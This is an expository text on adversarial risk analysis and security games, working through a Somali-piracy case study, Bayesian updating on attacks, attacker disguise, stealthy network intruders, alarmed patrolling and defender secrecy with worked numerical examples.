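Somali pirates seize ships in and around the Gulf of Aden and hold them and their crews for ransom. Sevillano, Rios Insua and Rios (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, used all three moves of the game and a simulated pirate to work out what the owner of a large Spanish tuna boat should do when the boat has to sail through the gulf. ABC News' *Armed men hijack UAE-owned cargo ship off Somali coast heightening tensions* (2026) reported in late November that Somali piracy had resurged this year after several years of relative calm.

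### The owner's options

The owner first chooses whether to do nothing, hire one armed guard, hire two better-equipped guards, or send the ship round the Cape of Good Hope, where there are no pirates. The pirates see her choice and decide whether to attack. If they capture the ship, she can refuse to respond, pay the ransom or ask the Navy to free it.

Sevillano and colleagues convert every consequence into euros. They value the boat at €7 million and a life at €2.04 million, a published estimate of the "statistical value of a life" for a Spanish person. They assume that four crew members die if the owner does not respond to the pirates, that two die if the Navy intervenes, and that any guards die in a successful attack. The ransom is €2.3 million, an average of recent payments, and a naval rescue costs €0.2 million in addition to the lives lost.

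| First defence | Its price | Chance that an attack succeeds | Total cost if she then ignores the pirates | If she pays | If she calls the Navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 15.16 | 2.30 | 4.28 |
| One guard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17.25 | 4.39 | 6.37 |
| Two guards | 0.15 | 0.05 | 19.39 | 6.53 | 8.51 |
| Cape route | 0.50 | No attack | | | |

Paying costs the least in every row, and always 1.98 less than the Navy, because by then the guards' wages and lives are lost whatever she does. So her second defence is to pay, whichever first defence she chose. The chances of success come from *Cutthroat Capitalism*, a Wired article by the journalist Scott Carney that treats piracy as a business.

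### The simulated pirates

The pirates get 0 if they stay at home, and an attack costs them 0.03. After that cost, a ransom leaves them 2.27, and a boat that nobody ransoms is worth 0.97, partly because they can use it as a mother ship for further attacks. Each pirate's death counts as a loss of 0.25. If the crew repels the attack, two pirates die and the total loss is 0.53. If the Navy comes, five die and the total loss is 1.28.

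The owner does not know how willing the pirates are to take risks, so she gives them the utility function $u_A(x) = e^{cx}$, where $x$ is their gain and a larger $c$ means they are more risk-seeking. She treats every $c$ between 0 and 20 as equally likely. She also assumes that they have about the same information as she does on the odds of capture, so she models their estimates with beta distributions centred on her own. The parameters are 40 and 60 for an unguarded ship, 10 and 90 for one guard, and 50 and 950 for two.

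The pirates' beliefs about the owner's response follow Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over sets of chances that add up to one. For an unguarded ship, every mix of chances for the three responses is equally likely. For a guarded ship, the owner assumes that the pirates expect a tough first defence to be followed by a tough second one. On average, they then put the chance that she pays a ransom at 0.40 and the chance that she turns to the Navy at 0.59 if there is one guard, and at 0.09 and 0.90 if there are two.

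The pirates can instead attack one of three other boats of the same kind within reach. The owner knows so little about these boats that she lets the pirates' estimate of the chance of capturing each one be anything from 0 to 1. She again treats every mix of responses as equally likely. Each simulated pirate compares attacking each of the four boats with staying at home.

### The advice

The forecast chance of an attack is 0.1931 if the owner does nothing, 0.0181 if she hires one guard and 0.0002 if she hires two. Sevillano and colleagues give her the utility $-e^{cx}$ for a cost $x$, so a larger $c$ now means a greater aversion to risk. If $c$ is 0.1 or 0.4, she should hire one guard, and pay the ransom if the pirates capture the ship anyway. If $c$ is 2, she should send the ship round the Cape.

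An unguarded voyage has an expected cost of $0.1931 \times 0.40 \times 2.3$, or 0.178. With one guard, the expected cost is $0.05 + 0.0181 \times 0.10 \times 4.34$, or 0.058. The last three columns below account for her dislike of risk by giving the guaranteed payment that she would find exactly as bad as the gamble.

| First defence | Forecast chance of attack | Expected cost | Equivalent sure cost at 0.1 | At 0.4 | At 2 |
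|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1931 | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.276 | 1.08 |
| One guard | 0.0181 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.071 | 1.28 |
| Two guards | 0.0002 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.90 |
| Cape route | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

At a risk aversion of 2, one guard is the worst of the four choices, because the owner cares about little except the worst outcome and the guard's death makes a capture more expensive. An owner with this risk aversion would pay about 2.1 million to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 4.39 million. Few shipping companies are likely to be that risk-averse, so the advice for most owners is to hire one guard.

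The ranking at 2 also depends on a very small probability, since two guards would rank above the Cape if the chance of an attack on a ship carrying them were below about 0.00006. Sevillano and colleagues report simulating 1,000 pirates, which can only give shares in multiples of 0.001, so the figure of 0.0002 cannot be a simple share from that run.

### How much rests on the forecast

Carney had already estimated the chance of an attack from past cases, at 0.005 per ship. If that rate applied to every ship, guarded or not, the expected cost would be 0.005 with no guards, 0.052 with one and 0.152 with two, so she should do nothing. Ruggeri's lecture slides, *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, reproduce a textbook calculation that uses the historical rate to compare the unguarded Suez route with the Cape. Suez is still better for a cautious owner with a risk aversion of 2, but the Cape is better at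 4.

Sevillano and colleagues fairly object that an average over all ships ignores the pirates' preferences, since pirates use observers and informers to pick their targets. But with the other forecasts unchanged, a risk-neutral owner should hire the guard only if the chance of an attack on her unguarded ship is above 0.063, about 13 times the historical average. For a risk aversion of 0.4, the threshold is 0.048. A tuna boat might face a risk that high, because the guard's fee covers six months, and a boat that fishes off Somalia for that long is exposed for much longer than a freighter that passes once. However, the forecast of 0.1931 is not based on that kind of evidence.

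It comes mostly from the number of boats. The range of appetites for risk is so wide that nearly all the simulated pirates care only about the ransom. Take one with the average appetite, 10. Offered 1.5 million for certain or one chance in a thousand of 2.27 million, he would take the gamble. A pirate like this picks the ship for which the chance of capture multiplied by the chance of a ransom is highest. Under the study's assumptions, the probability that this product is below $z$ for any one of the other boats is

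$$G(z) = z^2 - 2z\ln z.$$

For the owner's unguarded boat, the product is about $0.4y$, where $y$ is the pirate's estimate of the chance of a ransom and has density $2(1-y)$. The probability that her boat beats all three others is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2(1-y)\,G(0.4y)^3\,dy \approx 0.193.$$

This is almost exactly the study's forecast. If the four boats were equally attractive to the pirates, each would have a 0.25 chance of being attacked. Hers is a little lower because the pirates think the others are, on average, easier to capture. The same method gives about 0.02 with one guard and 0.0003 with two. These are close to the published figures and high enough that the Cape route still ranks above hiring two guards at a risk aversion of 2.

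Sevillano and colleagues chose three other boats for illustration, and they note that an attack would be less likely if there were more. With ten others, the formula gives an attack probability of about 0.025. An unguarded voyage then has an expected cost of 0.023, less than half the guard's fee, so a risk-neutral owner should do nothing. The advice to hire a guard therefore depends on how many other boats the pirates could attack, which an owner could find out much more easily than the pirates' appetite for risk.

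The odds of capture matter too. According to the Foreign Policy Association, a US official named Shapiro stressed that no ship with armed guards had been hijacked, and that guards usually only had to show themselves to divert attackers to easier targets. The first claim suggests that the 0.10 figure may be too high. If the overall chance of capture with one guard were below about 1 in 4,000 per voyage, rather than the study's implied 1 in 550, even an owner with a risk aversion of 2 should prefer one guard to the Cape. The second claim fits the simulation, in which the guard mainly sends the pirates to another boat. That makes him good value for this owner but not for shipowners as a group, which is the problem Bier found when separate owners each protect their own site.

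### If everything were common knowledge

Suppose instead that both sides know all the costs and odds, that the pirates are risk-neutral, and that there are no other boats. They know that the owner will pay after a capture. Attacking an unguarded ship then brings them, on average,

$$0.4 \times 2.27 - 0.6 \times 0.53 = 0.59,$$

and attacking a ship with one guard brings $0.1 \times 2.27 - 0.9 \times 0.53 = -0.25$. They attack the first and leave the second alone. The owner's expected costs are 0.92 with no guard, 0.05 with one, 0.15 with two and 0.50 by the Cape, so one guard is again best.

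The two methods agree here for different reasons, and only if the pirates are close to risk-neutral. A pirate who is sure of the ransom prefers attacking a ship with one guard to staying at home if his appetite for risk is above about 0.5, and a ship with two guards if it is above about 0.94. About 95 percent of the range the owner considered lies above both figures. If the pirates' appetite for risk were that high and they had no other boat to attack, they would attack her ship unless it took the Cape route. Her expected costs would then be 0.92 with no guard, 0.484 with one, 0.469 with two and 0.50 by the Cape. Two guards would have the lowest expected cost, but by a margin too small to mean much.

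### Will she call the Navy?

When the simulated pirates see a guard, they think the owner is more likely to call the Navy than to pay a ransom, although paying is still her best response. The common-knowledge solution would rule out this mistake, because pirates who knew her costs would see that the guard doesn't change her last move and would be certain that she would pay.

Correcting that belief for her boat alone, while leaving the pirates as unsure as before about the other three, raises the chance of an attack to about 0.7 with no guard and about 0.1 with one. Her expected cost becomes roughly 0.65 with no guard and 0.10 with one, against 0.16 with two. One guard is still best, but the forecast behind that choice was several times too low for an owner whose willingness to pay is well known.

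Pirates who keep track of past ransoms probably know that owners usually pay. De Groot, Rablen and Shortland (2012), in *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, studied 179 hijackings and found that the size of a ransom depends partly on a "reference ransom" set by earlier payments for the same type of ship. Outsiders, however, sometimes can't tell what freed a ship. When pirates released the cargo ship *Sward* and its 17 crew in 2026, security sources cited in allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026) said that a ransom had been paid. The same report described conflicting accounts from officials in the Somali region of Puntland and the federal government about whether ransoms or military pressure were freeing captured ships.

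The owner would gain a lot if the pirates were certain she would call the Navy. They would then lose 1.28 after a successful attack and 0.53 after a failed one, so no pirate would attack, whatever his attitude to risk, and she would not need a guard. But her threat to call the Navy would be credible only if a binding penalty, like the repair contract in the station and depot example, added more than 1.98 million to the cost of paying a ransom.

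A small change in the estimates would have the same effect. With two deaths in a naval rescue, paying is clearly cheaper. With one death, the rescue costs $0.2 + 2.04 = 2.24$, slightly less than the ransom of 2.3. The owner would then call the Navy, and pirates who knew this would leave the ship alone. Sevillano and colleagues admit that these consequences are uncertain and say they fixed them for simplicity. This simplification most needs testing, because the second defence depends on whether a rescue kills one person or two.

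### What happens after the ransom

The study ends when the owner has paid, but her payment affects other ships. Sevillano and colleagues recognise that paying does political harm, and suggest adding a charge for that harm to the price of a ransom. The charge would have to exceed 1.98 million to change the owner's response.

There is evidence that ransom payments harm other shipowners. In a blog post, SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says the \$1.2 million ransom for the Spanish fishing vessel *Playa de Bakio* in 2008 was twice the previous record for a fishing vessel and had a lasting effect on later ransoms. At a 2009 hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a speaker said that pirates had spent much of their ransom money on heavier weapons and bigger boat engines. In 2024, after pirates received \$5 million for the Bangladeshi ship *Abdullah*, Splash247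 reported a warning from the European naval force that the payment could set off a wave of hijackings of dhows, the region's traditional trading vessels, followed by attacks on merchant ships.

Pirates can use a captured ship to attack others before anyone ransoms it. According to allAfrica, the pirates who held the *Sward* used it to seize two Iranian fishing boats and another ship. In the study, a boat has this kind of value to the pirates only if the owner never responds, and she loses nothing when they use it against others.

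A single owner has little reason to consider how her payment affects later ransoms. If it raised each of them by 1 million euros, the increase would cost her an average of about 1,800 euros per voyage, because a ship with one guard has a 0.0018 chance of being captured. She would have to make roughly 1,100 voyages before that added up to the 1.98 million euros she saved by not calling the Navy, though 1,100 voyages is not many for all the owners together.

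Calling the Navy may have such effects too. De Groot and colleagues found that international naval enforcement had driven ransoms up. SIPRI's post recommends paying the local clans that shelter pirates, on condition that nobody holds a captured ship on their coast. This defence is not on the shipowner's list. No single owner could afford it, and most of the benefit would go to others.

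## What can the defender learn from the attack before she moves again?

The tuna boat's owner makes her last move when she pays the ransom, so anything she learned about the pirates from the attack comes too late to use. Many other defenders will face the same attacker again, and they can use the location of his first strike as evidence of what he wants before they move a guard. But an attacker who expects this may choose his first target to mislead them.

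### Updating on a strike

Let $\pi(\theta)$ again be the defender's probability for attacker type $\theta$ before the attack. After she has placed the first defence $d_1$ and seen the attack $a$, Bayes' rule gives her the revised probability

$$\pi(\theta \mid a, d_1) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta, d_1)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(\theta')\,P(a \mid \theta', d_1)}.$$

$P(a \mid \theta, d_1)$ is the probability that an attacker of type $\theta$ makes attack $a$ after seeing $d_1$. An attack changes the defender's beliefs about the attacker's type only if some types were more likely than others to make it.

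In the station and depot example, what the defender can learn from the attack depends on her first defence. If the guard is at the station, the damage-seeker strikes the depot and the publicity-seeker strikes the station, so she can infer the attacker's type from the target. If the guard is at the depot, both types strike the station and she learns nothing.

The same holds if attackers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the two types are equally likely and each picks the wrong site one time in ten. If the guard is at the station, a strike on the depot raises the probability that the attacker is a damage-seeker from 0.5 to 0.9. If the guard is at the depot, the probability stays at 0.5 whichever site the attacker strikes.

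### Two strikes

The same attacker now strikes twice. The defender can move the guard between strikes, and each site is worth as much at the second strike as at the first. Each type has probability 0.5, below the $4/7$ at which she would guard the station against a single strike.

Suppose first that each type of attacker picks his best target each time. If the defender guards the station first, she loses 36 on average. She then knows his type, which cuts her expected loss from the second strike from 32 to 20. If she guards the depot first, she loses 32 on average and learns nothing, so she keeps the guard there and loses another 32 on average.

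| Guard first at | Publicity-seeker's first strike | Loss from first strike | Guard then at | Loss from second strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Station | 36 | Depot after a depot strike, station after a station strike | 20 | 56 |
| Station | Depot, as a disguise | 64 | Depot | 32 | 96 |
| Depot | Station | 32 | Depot | 32 | 64 |

Guarding the station first looks like the better plan, because she loses 4 more on the first strike but 12 less on the second.

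The second row shows how the attacker can mislead the defender. With the guard at the station, the publicity-seeker expects 20 from striking the station and 16 from striking the depot. If he strikes the depot, the defender takes him for a damage-seeker and moves the guard there. He then strikes the unguarded station and expects 80 from this second strike, compared with 20 if he had struck the station first. He gives up 4 on the first strike to gain 60 on the second, and the defender loses 96. If she expects this, she should guard the depot first and lose 64.

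### Why the disguise holds

In a signalling game, an informed player acts, and the other player draws an inference from that action and replies. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) uses this game as a step between a one-shot Bayesian game and a game with many stages. Its solution is again a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which plans and beliefs must be consistent with each other.

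Suppose the guard starts at the station. In the equilibrium both types strike the depot, and the defender then guards the depot. She would have guarded the station if she had seen a strike there. Because both types strike the depot, she still assigns probability 0.5 to each type after the strike, and guarding the depot is then her best choice. The damage-seeker gets $64 + 24 = 88$ from the two strikes, and the publicity-seeker gets $16 + 80 = 96$.

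Neither type strikes the station first, so she cannot use Bayes' rule to form a belief after a station strike. The equilibrium holds only if she then puts probability at least $4/7$ on the publicity-seeker. If she put less on him, she would guard the depot after a station strike too, and the publicity-seeker would do better to strike the station twice, for $20 + 80 = 100$. The belief is reasonable because only a publicity-seeker could hope to gain from opening at the station. A damage-seeker could get at most $6 + 64 = 70$ that way, and he is sure of 88 by opening at the depot.

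The publicity-seeker cannot be honest in equilibrium here. If the defender expected honesty, she would take a depot strike as proof that the attacker was a damage-seeker, and the publicity-seeker would get 96 by striking the depot but only 40 by being honest.

When the prior probability that the attacker is the publicity-seeker exceeds $4/7$, he disguises himself only some of the time. If he always struck the depot, the defender would still think him the more likely type and guard the station, so he would give up 4 and gain nothing. If she expected him never to strike the depot, he could fool her completely by doing so. In equilibrium he strikes the depot just often enough that, after seeing a depot strike, she puts the probability that he is the publicity-seeker at exactly $4/7$. She then guards the station 14 times in 15. At a prior probability of 0.8, he disguises himself one time in three,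 and the defender's total loss is 53.3 if she guards the station first and 51.2 if she guards the depot first.

That result is odd, because against a single strike she would clearly guard the station at 0.8. The prospect of a second strike changes how probable the publicity-seeker must be before she should guard the station first. If the attacker treats each strike separately, this threshold falls to 0.40, because she will learn something useful. If he plans ahead, it rises to about 0.82.

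Even when a second strike is uncertain, the attacker has a reason to disguise his type whenever the defender would want to learn it. Suppose the second strike comes with probability $\beta$ and the two types are again equally likely. The defender gives up 4 by guarding the station first and gains $12\beta$ if the attacker is honest, so she wants the information only if $\beta$ is above $1/3$. The attacker gives up 4 by disguising his type and gains $60\beta$, so he benefits from the disguise whenever $\beta$ is above $1/15$.

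Real attackers may not plan for the next strike. If a share $s$ of publicity-seekers disguise themselves, the defender loses $56 + 40s$ by guarding the station first, which is less than 64 only if $s$ is below one fifth. So a defender who forecasts the attacker's behaviour instead of assuming an equilibrium would have to be fairly confident that he is short-sighted before she guarded the station first to learn his type.

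### Misleading a defender who learns

In some methods for security games, the defender learns the attacker's aims by trying a series of defences and watching how he responds. Gan, Guo and colleagues showed in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (NeurIPS 2019) that an attacker can defeat these methods by responding as a different type of attacker would. In their game, the defender commits to a probability of covering each target, and the attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards are on the day.

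In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 from A, 1 from B and nothing from a failed attack. If the defender knows these payoffs, she covers A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so he expects 0.75 from either target. The usual convention is that he breaks the tie in her favour, since she could tip him by covering her preferred target very slightly less. He therefore attacks A, and she loses 0.25 on average. If he instead acts throughout as if A were worth only 1 to him, she learns to cover each target half the time. He then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, while she loses 0.5.

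Gan and colleagues proved that the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. She could have worked out that strategy without knowing anything about him, so she gains nothing from learning. If the strategy covers every target some of the time and none all of the time, every optimal lie leads her to it, and one such lie is to pretend that her losses are his gains. Similarly, the publicity-seeker poses as a damage-seeker to get the defender to guard the depot, as she would if she had no information and the odds were even, or if she planned for the worst case.

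The theorem favours the attacker by assuming that he can imitate any type and that losses during the learning period do not count. It also assumes that he keeps up the pretence for good, which restricts him, because he could gain more by dropping it once the defender had settled on a defence. The publicity-seeker drops it at the second strike.

To counter this, they propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets her response to each type she might appear to be facing. In the example, she could cover B only 49 percent of the time whenever an even split looks best. An attacker who is pretending to value the targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretense. He would expect about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he gets by being honest.

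To compare policies, Gan and colleagues divide what the defender gets under a policy by what she would have got from an honest attacker of the same type, and take the lowest such ratio over all types. Her worst result would not distinguish good policies from bad ones, because an attacker whose gains are her losses holds her to the maximin result under every policy. When there are finitely many possible types, their algorithm finds the best policy in time polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types, and no type gains by lying under that policy. When the list of types is infinite or unknown, they suggest a rule of thumb for cases where the type she has learned would be indifferent between several targets. She steers him to one at random, favouring those where she loses least, so a liar cannot count on getting the target he wants.

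In randomly generated games, ignoring manipulation reduced the defender's payoff only a little. When each game also included a zero-sum attacker type, whose gains were the defender's losses, ignoring manipulation reduced her payoff a lot, and the best policy often recovered nearly all of the loss. An attacker can only pass for a type that the defender thinks possible, and in a security setting she will nearly always think the zero-sum type possible.

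The station and depot example shows how such a policy works and how little of the information from the first strike it may use. Suppose the defender guards the station first and commits to guarding the depot always after a depot strike and 14 times in 15 after a station strike. The publicity-seeker then gets 96 whether or not he disguises himself. If he breaks the tie by not disguising himself, her loss falls from 96 to 67.2. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first strike, which he now aims at the guarded station instead of the unguarded depot.

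The defender loses 64 if she simply guards the depot first. She can reduce this to 59.2 by also committing in advance to move the guard to the station with probability one in five if the first strike hits the depot. This makes it just worthwhile for a damage-seeker to open with a strike on the guarded depot, where she loses 16 instead of 32. The commitment must be binding, because once he has struck the depot she knows his type and would rather keep the guard there.

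### A stealthy intruder

In the examples so far, the defender knows that she has an attacker, but an intruder in a computer network may spend months looking like an ordinary employee. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, model this as a multistage game in which the user hides whether he is legitimate or hostile, and the defender hides whether she is sophisticated, with good training and detection, or primitive. At each stage the two act at the same time, and each sees the other's action only one stage later.

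No single action gives the user away, because legitimate users also encrypt their traffic and also trigger alerts. The defender therefore updates her beliefs a stage at a time. She does not track the whole history. She tracks a state $x^k$ that summarises it, such as which computer the user has reached by stage $k$. If $b^k(\theta)$ is her probability that he is type $\theta$, then

$$b^{k+1}(\theta) = \frac{\Pr(x^{k+1} \mid \theta, x^k)\, b^k(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \Pr(x^{k+1} \mid \theta', x^k)\, b^k(\theta')}.$$

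The user does the same with his beliefs about her. In an earlier version, *Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2018), only the user has a hidden type.

Backward induction alone cannot solve such a game, because the best action at each stage depends on the beliefs at that stage, and those beliefs depend on the strategy each type has followed in earlier stages. Huang and Zhu guess the beliefs, solve backwards for the strategies, recompute the beliefs from those strategies, and repeat until the beliefs and strategies are consistent. Where an exact equilibrium may not exist, they accept an approximate one, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy.

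They also need a rule for events that should never happen, and they reset the belief to its starting value. Under that rule, a defender who saw an unexpected strike on the station would go back to 0.5 and guard the depot, so the publicity-seeker would gain 4 by striking the station openly. But if she expected him to do that, she would recognise him, and he would return to the disguise. With the guard first at the station, the game would therefore have no exact equilibrium, and the disguise would be only an approximate equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ of 4 or more.

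Huang and Zhu's numerical case follows an attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a test case.

1. The user emails ordinary employees, managers or fake profiles that the defender has planted. The defender trains the employees, the managers or nobody to spot malicious messages. A hostile user who writes to a fake profile ends up in quarantine.
2. The user may try to gain higher access rights, which the defender can permit or restrict. Restricting them also gets in the way of a legitimate user.
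3. The user sends commands to the plant's sensors, encrypted or not. The defender monitors them selectively, which misses malicious commands that he has encrypted, or completely, which costs more.

The intruder falsifies sensor readings so that the plant runs at a lower profit. He avoids shutting it down, because a shutdown would reveal him and lead to repairs. The plant can recover by itself once he loses control of the sensors. In one simulated attack, he lost control of the first of two sensors after six hours, and the plant partly recovered over the next 16 hours. He lost the second after 36 hours, and the plant was back to normal about 13 hours later.

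Updating brought the defender's belief closer to the truth, and it helped most when her initial belief was badly wrong. It also changed the intruder's behavior. In the last stage, analyzed on its own, a defender who thought him likely enough to be hostile switched to complete monitoring, and he responded by sending harmless unencrypted commands more often, though they gained him nothing. Legitimate users always encrypted their commands, so an unencrypted one would have identified him as an intruder, but by the last stage he no longer had a reason to hide. The more suspicious the defender was at the start, the less likely the intruder was to reach the highest access levels.

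The intruder in this game cannot hide forever, because he must eventually do something harmful to gain anything. Not knowing his type still cost a sophisticated defender as much as \$55,570, though she could recover some of this by concealing her own type. A sophisticated defender earned up to 56 percent more than a primitive one. Preventing the intruder from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41 percent and cut his by up to 38 percent. Huang and Zhu conclude that waiting until the final stage to defend is usually too late.

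These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The losses at the plant come from a simulation, but Huang and Zhu set the payoffs for the email and access stages themselves, and they say the main difficulty of their approach is identifying payoffs and possible actions. A more robust result came from giving the defender false beliefs about the user. Her payoff rose in steps as the false belief approached the truth, because she changed her defence only when the belief crossed a threshold. The station example has one threshold, at $4/7$, and there too a false belief does no harm if it is on the same side of the threshold as the correct belief.

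### When she cannot see the whole attack

The defender can still use Bayes' rule when she sees only part of the attack, or no sign of it. Suppose she guards the station, both types are equally likely and honest, and she notices only strikes that succeed. A damage-seeker's strike on the unguarded depot fails one time in five, and a publicity-seeker's strike on the guarded station fails four times in five. If she knows that someone has struck but finds no damage, the probability of a publicity-seeker rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and she should leave the guard at the station. She still gets most of the benefit of seeing every attempt, because her expected loss from the second strike is 23.2, compared with 20 if she saw every attempt and 32 if she learned nothing.

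Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, consider a defender who gets only noisy signals of the attacker's situation and does not know his aims or whether he is rational. In their example, the attacker wants to contaminate a liquid-egg factory with a toxin. The defender uses the signals to track the attacker's situation, but at every stage she plans for his most damaging response. She holds no beliefs about his aims, so he cannot mislead her about them.

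Because of this caution, better information can make the defender do worse on average in Chang and White's model, which never happens in ordinary problems of this kind. The worst-case attacker she imagines acts on her information, so the more she knows, the better he chooses. This also means that the standard algorithms may not work, so Chang and White compute a lower bound on what she can achieve.

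### Answering an alarm

Alarms may show the defender exactly where an attack is happening, but not how many more attackers are waiting. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) studies one patroller who moves between targets on a network. Each target has a value and a time an attacker needs to take it, and the patroller stops an attack by arriving within that time. The attacker watches the patroller and has several people, each of whom he can use once. The paper's motivating example is the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015, three of which took place within about 1,150 metres of one another.

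Against a single attacker, the patroller's best plan is to wait at a well-chosen point and go straight to the target when the alarm sounds. Against two attackers, the first attack can be a decoy. Suppose two targets are at opposite ends of a line, and the patroller can get from one to the other just in time to stop an attack. If both alarms sound together, she can save both targets by starting at one end. But if the attackers strike the far end, wait until she has taken one step towards it, and then strike the end she has left, she can no longer save both.

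The possibility of a decoy can also change her route. In another of their examples, the shortest route to the target under attack takes three steps, but if she takes it, an attacker who waits until she has taken the first step is sure to succeed at one target. A four-step route still gets her there in time and keeps her close enough to the other target to save both.

Whether the defender should answer an alarm depends on what she can repair. Suppose here that a guard who arrives in time always stops an attack and that an unopposed attack always succeeds. The guard is at the station when an alarm sounds at the depot. If he stays, the defender loses 80. If he goes, she loses the station with probability $\rho$, the chance that a second attacker is waiting. Without repair, her expected loss from sending him is $100\rho$, so he should go only if $\rho$ is below 0.8. With repair, it is $40\rho$,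 which is always less than 80, so he should go even if he is sure that the attack on the depot is a decoy.

De Nittis and Gatti ask how much the defender loses if she plans for $k'$ attackers when there are actually $k$ and the attacker knows her guess. They do not assign probabilities to the number of attackers, arguing that a Bayesian game would need a separate branch for every possible number and that the attacker could not be expected to share the defender's probabilities.

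The paper's first measure divides the defender's result when she guesses the number of attackers wrong by her result when she guesses it right. Results are on a scale where 1 means losing nothing and 0 means losing the $k$ most valuable targets. In the worst case the ratio is zero, even if she is wrong by only one attacker in either direction. In a simple example, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99 and are too far apart for her to save both. One attacker strikes the target worth 0.99. If she knows he is alone, she saves it and scores 1. If she expects a second attacker, she stays near the other target, loses 0.99 and scores 0.01.

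That measure treats all mistakes as equally disastrous, so they prefer the difference between the two results. If no target is worth more than 1, the worst-case extra loss is close to

$$\begin{cases} k - k' & \text{if } k' < k, \\ k' - k & \text{if } k < k' < 2k, \\ k & \text{if } k' \ge 2k. \end{cases}$$

With three attackers, it works out as follows.

| Attackers she plans for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
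|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra targets she may lose | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In an alarm game, overestimating the number of attackers can hurt the defender as much as underestimating it by the same amount, for estimates up to twice the true number. A defender who overestimates guards against attackers who do not exist while real ones take targets she could have saved. In the worst-case model, by contrast, her guarantee still holds if she overestimates the attacker's budget.

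The results assume that every alarm is genuine and identifies the right target. In earlier work with colleagues, De Nittis and Gatti found that against a single attacker, the patroller should still wait for an alarm even if it leaves the exact target uncertain. If the system sometimes misses an attack, waiting can be arbitrarily bad, and the patroller may need to keep moving even when no alarm has sounded. They leave false alarms for later work, but note that an attacker with extra people can produce a similar effect with decoys.

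A defender who doesn't know how many attackers there are could follow a fixed rule that depends only on the alarms so far. De Nittis and Gatti proved that no such rule can guarantee a ratio better than $1/(k-1)$ against $k$ attackers, which is 0.11 for ten. Tossing a coin at each alarm and responding only on heads raises the ratio for ten attackers to 0.22 in the one family of layouts they examined, because the attacker can no longer be sure that a decoy will draw her away. With 100 attackers, both ratios are about 0.01. The coin toss may do worse in other layouts.

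## When does it pay the defender to keep secrets of her own?

An attacker can gain by disguising his aims. The defender can also hide information, such as where her guard stands, how vulnerable each site is, or how many resources she has. Police forces routinely keep such secrets, but in the basic models the defender usually should not.

Bier argues that the defender gains nothing from secrecy in equilibrium, because the attacker correctly infers what she has probably done. She could make the same allocation in public and he would respond in the same way. Openness also lets her choose a different allocation to influence him. By showing that the most valuable sites are well protected, she can push him towards less damaging ones, or deter him if attacking costs him enough. A defender does have a reason for secrecy if she has spent her money badly, protecting minor sites while leaving major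 ones open.

The argument requires that the defender can divide her resources as finely as she likes, with diminishing returns at each site. It also requires that the attacker knows what every site is worth and how well each defence works, and that a strong defence never makes a target more attractive to him. Secrecy can benefit the defender when any of these conditions fails.

### Where the guard stands

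Bier uses air marshals as an example of a resource that cannot be divided. If the government could put a tenth of a marshal on every flight, that might be its best plan, because with diminishing returns, spending half the money on a site protects it at least as well, on average, as a coin toss between spending all of it and none. But since each marshal can be on only one flight at a time, a budget too small to cover every flight deters more if nobody knows which flights have marshals.

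The single guard in the station and depot example does not divide either. Suppose that the attacker is the damage-seeker, to whom a successful strike is worth 30 on the station and 80 on the depot. With a visible guard at the depot, the defender loses 32. Now let her place the guard by a secret lottery each morning and announce only the odds. If he is at the station with probability $g$, a strike on the station succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.6g$ and one on the depot with probability $0.2 + 0.6g$. The attacker expects

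$$30(0.8 - 0.6g) = 24 - 18g \quad \text{from the station,} \qquad 80(0.2 + 0.6g) = 16 + 48g \quad \text{from the depot.}$$

These are equal at $g = 4/33$, about 0.12. When $g$ is just above this value, the attacker attacks the depot, where the guard still stands about seven days in eight, and the defender's expected loss is about 21.8. When $g$ is just below it, he attacks the station, and her expected loss is about 29.1 because she also pays for the repair.

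The plan works only if the attacker believes the announced odds. Once he has settled on the depot, the defender would prefer to keep the guard there every day, because that would cut her loss to 16. If he suspects she is doing this, he will go back to the station, and she will lose 29.1 if she has kept to the announced odds.

If the defender cannot commit to a strategy, both sides randomise in equilibrium. The guard is at the station with probability 4/33, as before, but the attacker now strikes the station two times in three, and she loses 26.7 on average. The announcement reduces that loss by about 4.8. It barely changes the guard's odds, but that tiny change is enough to make the attacker choose the depot if he trusts the announcement.

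An attacker who watches the sites for long enough can check the odds for himself, so the defender may want to let him watch. In *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues draw the same conclusion from theory. A defender who publicly commits to a set of odds always does at least as well as one who keeps her strategy secret, so she should advertise the odds as credibly as she can. However, they doubt that real attackers learn the exact odds by watching.

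A defender gains from hiding the guard even if nobody believes her. If she puts him at the station with probability 2/9, her expected loss is 26.7 whichever site the attacker strikes, compared with a worst-case loss of 32 when the guard is visible.

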